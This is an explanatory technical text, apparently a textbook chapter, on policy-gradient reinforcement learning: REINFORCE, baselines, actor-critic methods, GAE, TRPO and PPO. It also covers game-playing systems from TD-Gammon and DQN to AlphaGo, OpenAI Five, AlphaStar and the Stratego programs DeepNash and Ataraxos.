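Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this rule belongs to a much larger family, which he had been developing in reports since 1986. He named the family REINFORCE. Its members can train neural networks that respond to a state and pick their outputs at random, and they change each weight $w$ by

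$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial w}$$

The derivative measures how strongly an increase in the weight would raise the log-probability of the action just taken. The update makes that action more likely if the reward $r$ is above the *baseline* $b$, and less likely if it is below.

Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, trace the mathematics behind the rule back to papers of the late 1960s on how the average performance of a random process depends on its parameters. Those papers showed that a single simulation can provide an estimate of the whole gradient. Changing each parameter slightly in turn and rerunning the simulation would take far too long when there are many parameters.

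### Deriving the update

Take a single choice with no state. The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_a r(a)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a)$. This sum includes every action, but the learner sees the reward only for the action it takes. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_\theta(a)$ turns the sum into an average over the policy's own choices:

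$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\,\frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\,\big]$$

The last step holds because the derivative of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's derivative divided by the quantity. The learner can therefore estimate the gradient by taking one action and multiplying the reward by the derivative of the action's log-probability. This estimate is correct on average because dividing by the probability corrects for likely actions appearing more often in the data.

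The derivation never differentiates the reward, so the learner needs only its numerical value. That value can come from a game's result, a sensor or a person's opinion.

Williams's Theorem 1 shows that, for any baseline that does not depend on the action just taken, the average update never points away from the gradient of expected reward (their inner product is never negative). If all the step sizes are positive, this product is zero only where the gradient is zero. If all the weights share one step size $\alpha$, the average update is exactly $\alpha \nabla J$. His Theorem 2 extends the result to episodes with one reward at the end, using the sum of the log-probability derivatives over all the steps. Both theorems describe only the average update, so a single update can be far off.

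### Baselines

Suppose a policy chooses between action A, with a reward of 10, and action B, with a reward of 9. One parameter, a *logit*, sets the probabilities. They are equal when it is zero, and raising it favours A. At zero, the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so a single sample gives one of two gradient estimates:

- If the policy takes A, the estimate is $10 \times 0.5 = +5$.
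- If the policy takes B, the estimate is $9 \times (-0.5) = -4.5$.

The average of the two is 0.25, which is the true gradient. But half the samples have the wrong sign, and both estimates are about 20 times too large in magnitude. Their standard deviation is 4.75, so the learner must average 361 samples to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient.

With a baseline of 9.5, the estimate is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ after A and $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$ after B, so the noise is gone. The average stays the same for any baseline, because the baseline only adds a multiple of $\sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a)$ to it, and this sum is zero since the probabilities always add up to 1.

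The average reward removes all the noise here only because the two actions are equally likely. Once A has a probability of 0.8, the average reward is 9.8 and the two estimates are 0.04 and 0.64, while the true gradient is 0.16. A baseline of 9.2 would make both estimates 0.16. Williams noted that the baseline that minimizes variance is generally not the average reward and is harder to estimate, and that Peter Dayan had found only a slight gain from using it in simulations.

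A baseline can also affect which action the policy ends up with. Without one, the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, because the rewards of 10 and 9 are both positive. Williams compared this to a random walk that drifts towards one barrier but can still end at the other. The reward-inaction automaton always settles on a single action, and there is always some chance that it is the worse one. Suppose the worse action starts at 50%, and each time the automaton takes it, its probability moves a tenth of the way to 1. The chance that the automaton never takes the better action is about 1 in 360, and it can also settle on the worse action after trying both. Any baseline between 9 and 10 would prevent the policy from settling on the worse action, because taking either action would then make A more likely.

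For continuous actions such as steering angles, Williams used a bell curve with an adjustable mean and width. When an angle does better than the baseline, the mean moves towards it. The curve also narrows if the angle was within one standard deviation of the mean, and widens if it was further out. The system therefore learns both where to explore and how much.

In simulations, however, Williams found REINFORCE very slow even when it succeeded. The version for whole episodes was especially slow, because it spreads credit evenly over everything that came before the reward. He also had no general theory of whether the learning would converge.

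### The policy gradient theorem

When a task has many steps, changing the policy changes both what the system does in each state and which states it reaches. For example, if a robot becomes more likely to turn left at a junction, it will spend more time in the rooms on the left. How much more depends on the layout of the building, which the robot may not know.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the learner doesn't have to work out the second effect. For the expected return $J$ from a given starting state, their policy gradient theorem is

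$$\nabla J = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the number of times the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. The formula contains this count but not its derivative, so the learner can sample states by following its current policy, without a model of how the environment would respond to a different one.

The proof starts from the fact that a state's value is the average of its action values, $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$. Differentiating this product gives one term with $\nabla\pi$ and another with $\nabla Q^\pi$. An action value consists of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The reward for an action and the probabilities of the next state don't depend on the policy's parameters, so only the next state's value has a derivative:

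$$\nabla V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, \pi)\,\nabla V^\pi(s')$$

This has the same form as the Bellman equation, with the first sum in place of the reward. Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself adds up that sum over every state the policy goes on to visit, which gives the theorem. In the robot example, the action value of turning left already includes the benefit of spending more time in the rooms on the left.

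In practice, $Q^\pi$ is also unknown. Replacing it with the return that followed each action gives a form of REINFORCE. Rewards from before an action can be left out because the action could not have affected them.

### Reasons for adjusting the policy directly

Sutton and his co-authors had two main objections to learning values and then choosing the action with the highest one. Such a policy is deterministic, but the best policy is sometimes random. Suppose a robot cannot tell two junctions apart, and the exit is on the left at one and on the right at the other. A robot that always turns the same way goes wrong at one of them every time, whereas a robot that turns at random will eventually get through both. (If the state contains everything relevant, some deterministic policy is always as good as any other policy, so this objection applies when information is missing.)

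They also objected that a tiny change in an estimate can completely change which action the policy takes. If two actions have estimated values of 0.500 and 0.501, a correction of 0.002 to either one can switch the policy from always taking one action to always taking the other. Earlier researchers had shown that such jumps can prevent Q-learning and Sarsa from settling on any policy, even in simple problems with simple function approximators. By contrast, raising the logit in the two-action example from 0 to 0.01 changes the probability of A from 50% to 50.25%.

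Baxter and Bartlett add that a policy based on approximate values can get worse after an update, by as much as the largest error in any state's value. This can happen even when the approximator can represent values that would lead to the best policy. Small steps along the true gradient avoid this problem, but a learner has only a noisy estimate of that gradient.

### Adding a critic

Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE "learns much more slowly" than methods that use value functions and had received relatively little attention. They thought a learned value function was probably essential for learning quickly. But Nathan Lambert writes in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* that several language-model projects have since had promising results from REINFORCE-style training without a value function.

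In *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis attributed REINFORCE's slowness partly to the fact that it estimates the gradient from scratch after each change to the policy. A critic carries information over from one episode to the next, and this information remains useful as long as the policy changes slowly.

The critic can replace the return with a TD error, as in the pole-balancing system of 1983. If the critic's values are exactly right, the average TD error after an action is that action's advantage:

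$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t) \mid s_t, a_t\,\big] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - V^\pi(s_t) = A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$$

The actor can therefore update after every step, multiplying the TD error by the derivative of the action's log-probability. The critic's value for the current state is the baseline, and its value for the next state replaces the rewards still to come. An error in the next state's value can push the policy in the wrong direction even on average, while an error in the current state's value only adds noise, as with any baseline.

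A critic can estimate action values inaccurately and still give the exact policy gradient. Sutton and colleagues proved that this happens when the critic's estimate is a weighted sum of the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities, with the weights chosen to fit the true action values as closely as possible. The remaining errors then cancel out in the gradient, however large they are. Konda and Tsitsiklis reached the same conclusion independently. A policy with 100 parameters, for example, needs a critic with only 100 weights, even if there are a million states. Most practical critics, including those based on neural networks, don't meet these conditions.

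The critic evaluates a policy that the actor keeps changing, so its estimates may always be out of date. Konda and Tsitsiklis addressed this by making the actor's step sizes shrink faster than the critic's, so that the policy eventually stays almost fixed while the critic updates its estimates. With a TD(1) critic, which learns from full outcomes, they proved that the gradient converges to zero if the policy's parameters stay bounded. For $\lambda$ below 1, they proved only that the gradient repeatedly becomes small, and guaranteeing a smaller gradient requires a $\lambda$ closer to 1. They still expected lower values of $\lambda$ to work better in practice because they reduce noise.

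The actor in these algorithms relied on the critic's action values. Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2007) gave the first convergence proofs for actors that learn directly from TD errors in *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms*. When the critic is approximate, their algorithms converge to a local maximum of the average reward plus a term that depends on the critic's errors. This point may not be a local maximum of the average reward alone. They also recount that actor-critic methods were among the earliest in the field, became less popular in the 1990s as researchers turned to simpler methods based on action values, and returned when those methods proved hard to combine with function approximation.

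### Generalized advantage estimation

Choosing between a single TD error and the full return involves the same trade-off as in learning values: the TD error has less noise but depends on the critic's accuracy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a compromise that applies the idea of TD($\lambda$) to advantages. Writing $\delta_t$ for the TD error at step $t$, the estimate is

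$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

This weighted sum of TD errors connects temporal-difference learning to policy gradients, because the critic's prediction errors determine how the policy changes. The sum includes only the first error when $\lambda = 0$, while at $\lambda = 1$ the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, as they did in the forecasts of Saturday's weather, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. Each estimate equals the current TD error plus $\gamma\lambda$ times the next estimate (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026), so a program can compute the estimates backwards from the end of an episode.

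Suppose a program has three moves left in a game and its critic estimates the chance of winning at 0.6. The estimate rises to 0.75 after the first move and falls to 0.5 after the second, and the third move wins. With no discounting, the TD errors are 0.15, −0.25 and 0.5, and the advantage estimates are as follows.

| | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
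| $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The second move was a mistake according to the critic's estimates. With $\lambda = 0$ the program becomes less likely to repeat it, which is right if those estimates are good, but with $\lambda = 1$ the program becomes more likely to repeat it, because it won the game. Over many games with $\lambda = 1$, a real mistake would still have a negative advantage on average, since it would lead to more losses, but the program would need more games to learn to avoid it.

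Schulman and colleagues considered bias a more serious problem than noise. More data reduces noise, but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data. They pointed out that a $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas a discount factor below 1 introduces it even with a perfect critic if the aim is to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards. This is because discounting gives little weight to effects that appear much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps after an action, or about 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. In their experiments the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$. Simulated two-legged and four-legged robots learned to run with the method, and the two-legged tasks took the equivalent of one to two weeks of real-time experience.

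### Trust regions

The gradient shows which way to change the policy but not how far. In supervised learning, a step that is too large does limited harm because the training data stay the same. In reinforcement learning, too large a step may produce a policy that fails immediately, and the next batch of data will then consist mostly of failures.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, looked for steps that could be shown to be safe. They started from an identity published by Kakade and Langford in 2002. It states that the new policy's return equals the old policy's return plus the old policy's advantages, added up along the path that the new policy takes:

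$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The learner's data come from the old policy, so it cannot compute this directly. It can compute a substitute, $L_\pi(\pi')$, which uses the new policy's action probabilities but the states that the old policy visited. The substitute is accurate for very small changes. Schulman and his co-authors proved that for larger ones

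$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The *KL divergence* measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage. A learner that always maximised the right-hand side using exact advantages would never make its policy worse.

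Unfortunately, the steps this allows are tiny. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and, in every state, the policy chooses with equal probability between an action with an advantage of +1 and one with −1. The largest advantage is then 1, so $C$ is 39,600. Moving the better action from 50% to 51% everywhere would raise $L$ by 2, but the penalty would be about 7.9, so the bound could not rule out that the change makes the policy worse. The bound's right-hand side is highest for a shift of about 0.13 percentage points.

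The practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore drops the penalty and maximises $L$ while keeping the average KL divergence below a fixed limit. It uses the average instead of the worst case because a program can't check every state. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* reports that the algorithm still tends to improve steadily, though the proof no longer covers it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave a weaker guarantee, which limits how much worse the policy can get in one step, depending on the size of the trust region. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains language models on checkable answers, starts from the same bound as TRPO and also replaces the maximum with an average over a batch.

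### PPO

TRPO is fairly complicated to implement. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) sought similar stability with an algorithm, PPO, that needs only ordinary gradient steps. PPO collects a batch of data with the current policy and estimates the advantages, usually with a critic and generalized advantage estimation. It then makes several passes over the batch before discarding it. Repeated passes use the data more fully, but they move the policy away from the one that produced the data.

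PPO tracks this movement with the ratio $\rho$ of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This is the importance-sampling weight described earlier. For each action, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a small constant such as 0.2, and clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of it.

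Suppose an action has become 1.5 times as likely and its advantage is +1. The unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. Raising the probability further would not change this minimum, so the action no longer contributes to the gradient. If the advantage is −1 instead, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, the minimum is −1.5, and the gradient continues to push the probability down. The clip therefore removes the incentive to go too far in a direction that seems good, but still lets the gradient correct a mistake. If the action has become half as likely, its gradient vanishes only when the advantage is negative.

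The ratios can still leave the range from 0.8 to 1.2 despite the clip, because all the actions share the same parameters and updates for other actions can push a ratio outside it. The clip also limits only the change from one batch to the next. If an action's probability started at 0.1% and grew by a factor of 1.2 with every batch, it would pass 50% after 35 batches.

Schulman and colleagues tested variants of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with a clip of 0.2, and 0.74 with the best KL penalty. With neither a clip nor a penalty it was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. They also compared PPO with two other actor-critic methods on 49 Atari games. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, but over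 the last 100 episodes it led in only 19, while the more complicated ACER led in 28. The Atari results are better evidence that PPO learns quickly than that it ends up with better policies.

The PPO paper describes the clipped objective as a lower bound, meaning a bound on the unclipped objective, which itself only approximates the true return. Many programs use the version without a KL term, which, as *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out, lacks the guarantee of improvement that motivated trust regions, so the case for PPO rests on experiments.

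### Local optima and untried actions

The strongest convergence result in the 2000 paper by Sutton and colleagues applies to any policy that is a smooth enough function of its parameters, which includes many neural networks. This is an advantage over temporal-difference learning, which can diverge with nonlinear functions. But the proof also requires bounded rewards, step sizes that shrink to zero while their sum is infinite, and the special kind of critic described above, fitted exactly after each update. Under these conditions the gradient converges to zero, which usually means the policy has reached a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

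A local optimum can be far from the best policy. Suppose a system sets two switches independently and at random. It earns 10 if both are on, 5 if both are off and 0 otherwise. If each switch is on 30% of the time, turning the first one on earns $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ on average, and leaving it off earns $0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$. The same is true of the second switch, so following the gradient makes the system less likely to turn either one on. It ends up leaving both off and earning 5. If it had started with each switch on half the time, it would have learned to turn both on and earn 10.

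Learning can also stall where there is no local optimum. In the earlier choice between two actions, suppose the reward is 1 for A and 10 for B, and the policy already takes A 99.9% of the time. The gradient is about 0.009, compared with 2.25 if the actions were equally likely. A batch of 100 choices has a 90% chance of not including B, in which case the data contain no information about B's reward. A's reward is almost the same as the baseline, so the policy barely changes. The average update is still correct, but nearly all of it comes from the few batches that include B.

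A policy can become this lopsided early in training, while its estimates are still poor. A common precaution is to add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Williams and Jing Peng tried this in 1991 and found that it helped on some tasks, and PPO includes it as an option. The bonus keeps the policy trying alternatives, but it also changes the objective, so the policy ends up somewhat more random than if it were trained on reward alone.

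## What game-playing systems showed

Most of the convergence proofs don't cover neural networks, and none of them shows whether a network trained on rewards will become good at anything difficult. Researchers could test this with games, because a computer can easily play millions of them. The successful programs usually combined temporal-difference learning or policy gradients with search, human examples or hand-written rules, so judging what either method contributed requires knowing which parts of the program it trained.

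### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 pieces each around a board. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start. A player who takes all their pieces off the board before the opponent has taken any off wins a gammon, which counts double.

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) of IBM used TD(λ) to train a neural network to play backgammon, apparently the first use of the algorithm on such a complex task. The network had 198 inputs, which encoded where the pieces stood and whose turn it was, and a single layer of up to 40 hidden units. Its outputs estimated each side's chances of a win and of a gammon. The system had no built-in knowledge of backgammon apart from the rules.

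The network chose the moves for both sides by scoring every position it could legally reach and moving to the best one. TD(λ), with λ = 0.7, updated the network after each move, and the system had no separate policy to train. The first games were close to random and could last thousands of moves, whereas games between competent humans last 50 or 60.

Tesauro had little theoretical reason to expect success. The proofs available to him covered linear predictions of a fixed process, but this network was nonlinear and its play changed as it learned. He thought it might settle on a strategy that was consistent with its own predictions but poor. After 200,000 games and two weeks of computing, the largest network won 66.2% of 10,000 games against Gammontool, a program typical of commercial ones, compared with about 1% for untrained networks.

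Tesauro also trained identical networks by supervised learning, on more than 15,000 positions for which an expert had marked the best move. The best of these won 59.4% of its games against Gammontool and 45% against the self-taught network. Since the two networks differed only in their training, their match is stronger evidence for the method than a match against an unrelated program. He suggested that one reason for the gap is that a network trained to imitate an expert can reach complicated positions it cannot evaluate, while a self-taught network at least practises on the positions its own play produces.

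*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes later versions of TD-Gammon, which added hand-designed inputs such as the strength of a blockade. These versions played small numbers of games against some of the world's best players.

| Version | Training games | Lookahead | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | Own move | 51 games against three experts | Lost by 13 points |
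| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | Own move and reply | 38 exhibition games | Lost by 7 points |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1.5 million | Own move and reply | 40 games against Bill Robertie | Lost by 1 point |

Forty games of backgammon are too few to separate players of nearly equal strength, because dice and doubled stakes make the results vary so much. But Robertie, a former world champion, judged TD-Gammon 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought its positional judgement was far better than his own, though he found its technique weaker in positions where a player can calculate the answer.

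TD-Gammon also changed how people played. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, nearly all experts had for about 30 years moved a piece to a useful point where the opponent could easily hit it. The program's analysis favoured a different move, which split the two rearmost pieces. A few top players tried it after Robertie published the analysis in 1992, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared from tournaments. (It later returned for the roll of 2-1.)

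The network played this well even though its predictions were often off by a tenth of a point, which is much more than the difference between good moves. Tesauro gave the example of two moves whose true chances of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843 is very accurate but picks the wrong move, while one that estimates them at 0.719 and 0.621 is inaccurate but picks the right one. The positions a player can reach from one roll are similar, so the network tends to make similar errors on all of them, and these errors cancel when it compares the moves.

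Tesauro gave several reasons why backgammon suited the method. The dice lead the learner into varied positions, so it explores without choosing random moves. Because pieces move backwards only when hit, even random games end and produce a result to learn from. Small changes in a position tend to change the chance of winning only slightly, which makes that chance easier for a network to estimate. Finally, simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" are enough to play better than a typical human beginner, and the network learned these first. He expected chess and Go to lack most of these advantages and to need some artificial source of randomness.

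### DQN and the Atari games

TD-Gammon learned from its own current play. DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games from the screen, also learned from old data, which put it at risk of the divergence that the deadly triad can cause. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2013) used Q-learning to train a network that estimated the value of each joystick action from the last four frames.

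The first remedy was a *replay memory*. A program that learns from each frame as it arrives sees long runs of similar frames. If the ball stays on the left of the screen for a while, every update fits the network to that situation and may spoil its estimates for others. DQN stored its last million steps and trained on random batches of them. This mixed old and new situations and let the program use each step several times. Reusing old steps required an off-policy method such as Q-learning.

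The second remedy, the *target network*, came with Mnih and colleagues' *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). DQN computed its targets from a copy of the network that stayed fixed for 10,000 updates at a time. In the earlier example of two states with values $w$ and $2w$, every update raised the target along with the estimate. With a fixed copy and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target stays at $1.8\,w_{\text{old}}$, and $w$ approaches it and stops. The next copy starts from the larger value, so $w$ still grows by a factor of up to 1.8 with each refresh, but much more slowly than it would without the fixed copy.

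The 2015 paper tested both remedies in shorter training runs. The table gives average scores for three of the five games tested.

| | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both remedies | 317 | 2,894 | 1,089 |
| Replay memory only | 241 | 823 | 826 |
| Target network only | 10 | 1,003 | 373 |
| Neither | 3 | 276 | 302 |

The replay memory mattered most in Breakout and Space Invaders, but in Seaquest the target network alone did slightly better than the replay memory alone. Both helped in every game, which is good evidence that instability was an obstacle in practice, not only in theory.

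The 2013 version trained for 10 million frames on each of seven games. It beat earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. The 2015 version trained for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play, on each of 49 games, using the same network design and settings for all of them. It beat earlier learning methods on 43 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29, on a scale where random play counts as zero.

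DQN's results ranged from over 1,300% of the human score in *Breakout* to zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb down ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before earning any points. DQN explored by occasionally pressing a random button, which almost never produces such a sequence, so it had no reward to learn from.

Later systems attacked these weaknesses separately. Double DQN reduced Q-learning's overestimation of values by using one network to choose the best next action and another to evaluate it. Agent57 (2020) added rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations and became the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. It scored about 9,350 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with about 4,750 for the human tester. But it needed around 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to pass the benchmark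 in its slowest game. *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (Kapturowski et al., 2022) cut the requirement to 390 million frames.

### AlphaGo and its successors

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with three main neural networks, only one of which was trained with policy gradients. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver et al., 2016) describes the training in order.

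The first network learned to imitate human players from about 30 million positions in their games, and it predicted their moves correctly 57% of the time. The second started as a copy of the first and then learned, through REINFORCE, from the results of games against earlier versions of itself. After about 1.28 million games and one day of training, it won more than 80% of its games against the first.

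The third was a value network, which estimated who would win from a given position if the second network played both sides. The team trained it on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game and labelled with that game's result. This was supervised learning from final outcomes, without bootstrapping. Taking one position per game mattered because neighbouring positions share a result. When the team trained on whole human games instead, the network partly memorised them, and its error on new games was about twice its error on the training games.

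During a match, the search used the imitation network to suggest moves and judged the resulting positions by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game. The network trained by policy gradients was the stronger player on its own but made worse suggestions for the search, which the researchers attributed to its concentrating on a single move where humans consider several. It was therefore not used directly in the matches. It generated the games from which the value network learned, and these produced better value estimates than games played by the imitation network. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

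AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and replaced these networks with one that had two outputs, a probability for each move and a value. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 20% and move B 50%. The search then plays out 1,600 continuations, guided by these probabilities and by the network's values for the positions it reaches, and finds that A leads to better positions. If it spends 70% of its continuations on A and 20% on B, those shares become the training target for the move probabilities. The network learns by minimising

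$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a p_{\text{search}}(a)\,\log p(a)$$

where $v$ is the predicted value, $z$ is the game's result (+1 or −1), $p$ gives the network's move probabilities and $p_{\text{search}}$ gives the shares from the search. (The full formula also includes a small penalty on large weights.)

This method is closer to Bellman's dynamic programming, in which a learner alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, than to a policy gradient or temporal-difference learning. The network is trained to imitate its own search, which usually plays better than the network alone, whereas a policy gradient in the usual sense multiplies the log-probability of the move played by the reward. The value output is trained on the final result instead of the next prediction, which temporal-difference learning would use. The search does pass the network's estimates of later positions back to earlier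 moves, much as Samuel's checkers program did, so those estimates indirectly train the move probabilities.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. Its chess version trained on 44 million games in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against the leading chess program, Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839.

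All these programs used the rules of the game to look ahead. MuZero (2020) instead learned a model that predicted rewards, values and moves, and used it to search. It trained its values on $n$-step temporal-difference targets with $n = 10$ in Atari games, where points arrive throughout, and on the final result in board games. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and its median Atari score was about 20 times the human benchmark. It still scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it never found a reward to learn from.

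### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Policy gradients played a much larger part in two systems for team and strategy games. Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five. Each team sees only part of the map, and a match lasts about 45 minutes, during which each player makes roughly 20,000 decisions. OpenAI Five learned the game with PPO, using a critic and generalized advantage estimation. It played about 80% of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones. Its reward included points for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold, because a reward only at the end of such a long match would have made learning slow.

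OpenAI Five trained for ten months and, by OpenAI's estimate, played about 45,000 years of game time. An early version lost two matches against professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, and then won 7,215 of 7,257 games against the public. These matches used only 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI had repeatedly altered the program during training, so it trained a new one from scratch with the final design. That took two months, and the new program won more than 98% of its games against the original.

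AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, began by imitating almost a million human games. This alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained as an actor-critic, with TD(λ) for the critic and corrections for slightly outdated data. Its opponents were a *league* of other agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. An early version won 10 of 11 games against two professionals. The final version, trained for 44 days, played under stricter limits on its speed and its view of the map. It ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the game's three races. Human data still mattered after the imitation stage, because training included a KL penalty for moving too far from human play.

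### Hidden information and random play

Both systems kept a variety of opponents because self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as rock-paper-scissors shows. A player who always makes the same choice loses every round once the opponent notices. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, a player who chooses at random, picking each option a third of the time, averages zero against anybody. When both players do this, they are at the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

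In chess, a player who knew the true value of every position could always choose the best move. Knowing the true values is not enough in rock-paper-scissors, where players choose without seeing each other's choice. At equilibrium, all three options have a value of exactly zero, so a player could not tell from the values that they should choose each with equal probability. If a system picked the option with the highest estimated value, its choice would depend on tiny estimation errors, and an opponent could exploit that. A policy network can represent the probabilities directly.

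A policy trained against copies of itself may still fail to learn a mixed strategy. Suppose a policy for rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50% of the time and the others 25% each, with a win scoring 1 and a loss −1. Against a copy of itself, paper scores $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ on average, rock scores 0 and scissors scores −0.25. Training therefore shifts the policy towards paper, which eventually makes scissors the best choice, and after that rock. The policy can keep circling the even mix without ever reaching it.

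Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, stopped the circling by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They illustrate the method with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Both players start with a reference policy that shows heads 99.9% of the time, and play settles at 89.6% heads for the first player and 26.3% for the second. These policies become the new reference and the process repeats. It provably approaches the equilibrium in small games like this one, where the equilibrium is 50% heads for each player.

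DeepNash, their program for Stratego, applied the idea to neural networks, where the proof no longer holds. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. There are about $10^{66}$ possible arrangements for each side, far too many for the search methods that had worked in poker, so DeepNash played without search. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its network had one output for the value and three for the policy, for arranging the pieces, selecting one to move and choosing where to move it. The policy learned by a form of policy gradient, using bootstrapped value estimates.

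DeepNash learned to bluff although it was trained only to win. In one game it chased a strong piece with a hidden Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were the strongest piece. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy, which can capture the strongest piece, and lost the Spy. Perolat and colleagues note that they use words like "deception" only because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way.

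In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and placed third in its all-time ranking. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) consider this weak evidence of DeepNash's strength. They report that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that its opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. These critics built a rival system, but a later result supports their view. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

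Ataraxos also learned from self-play, starting with strong regularisation and large updates and reducing both as training went on. Reducing the regularisation too quickly made the program improve fast and then stall, because its play had become too predictable. One network arranged the pieces, learning from final outcomes, and another moved them, learning from a λ-weighted mixture of predictions and outcomes. During a match, a third network guessed the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program searched by playing out possible moves against those guesses.

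Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer earned money for each win or draw and knew the program would not adapt to him, so he had the incentive and the opportunity to look for weaknesses. The program had trained on about 163 million games for under $8,000. Sokota and colleagues put DeepNash's training at 5.5 billion games and estimate its cost at $3 million to $4.5 million.

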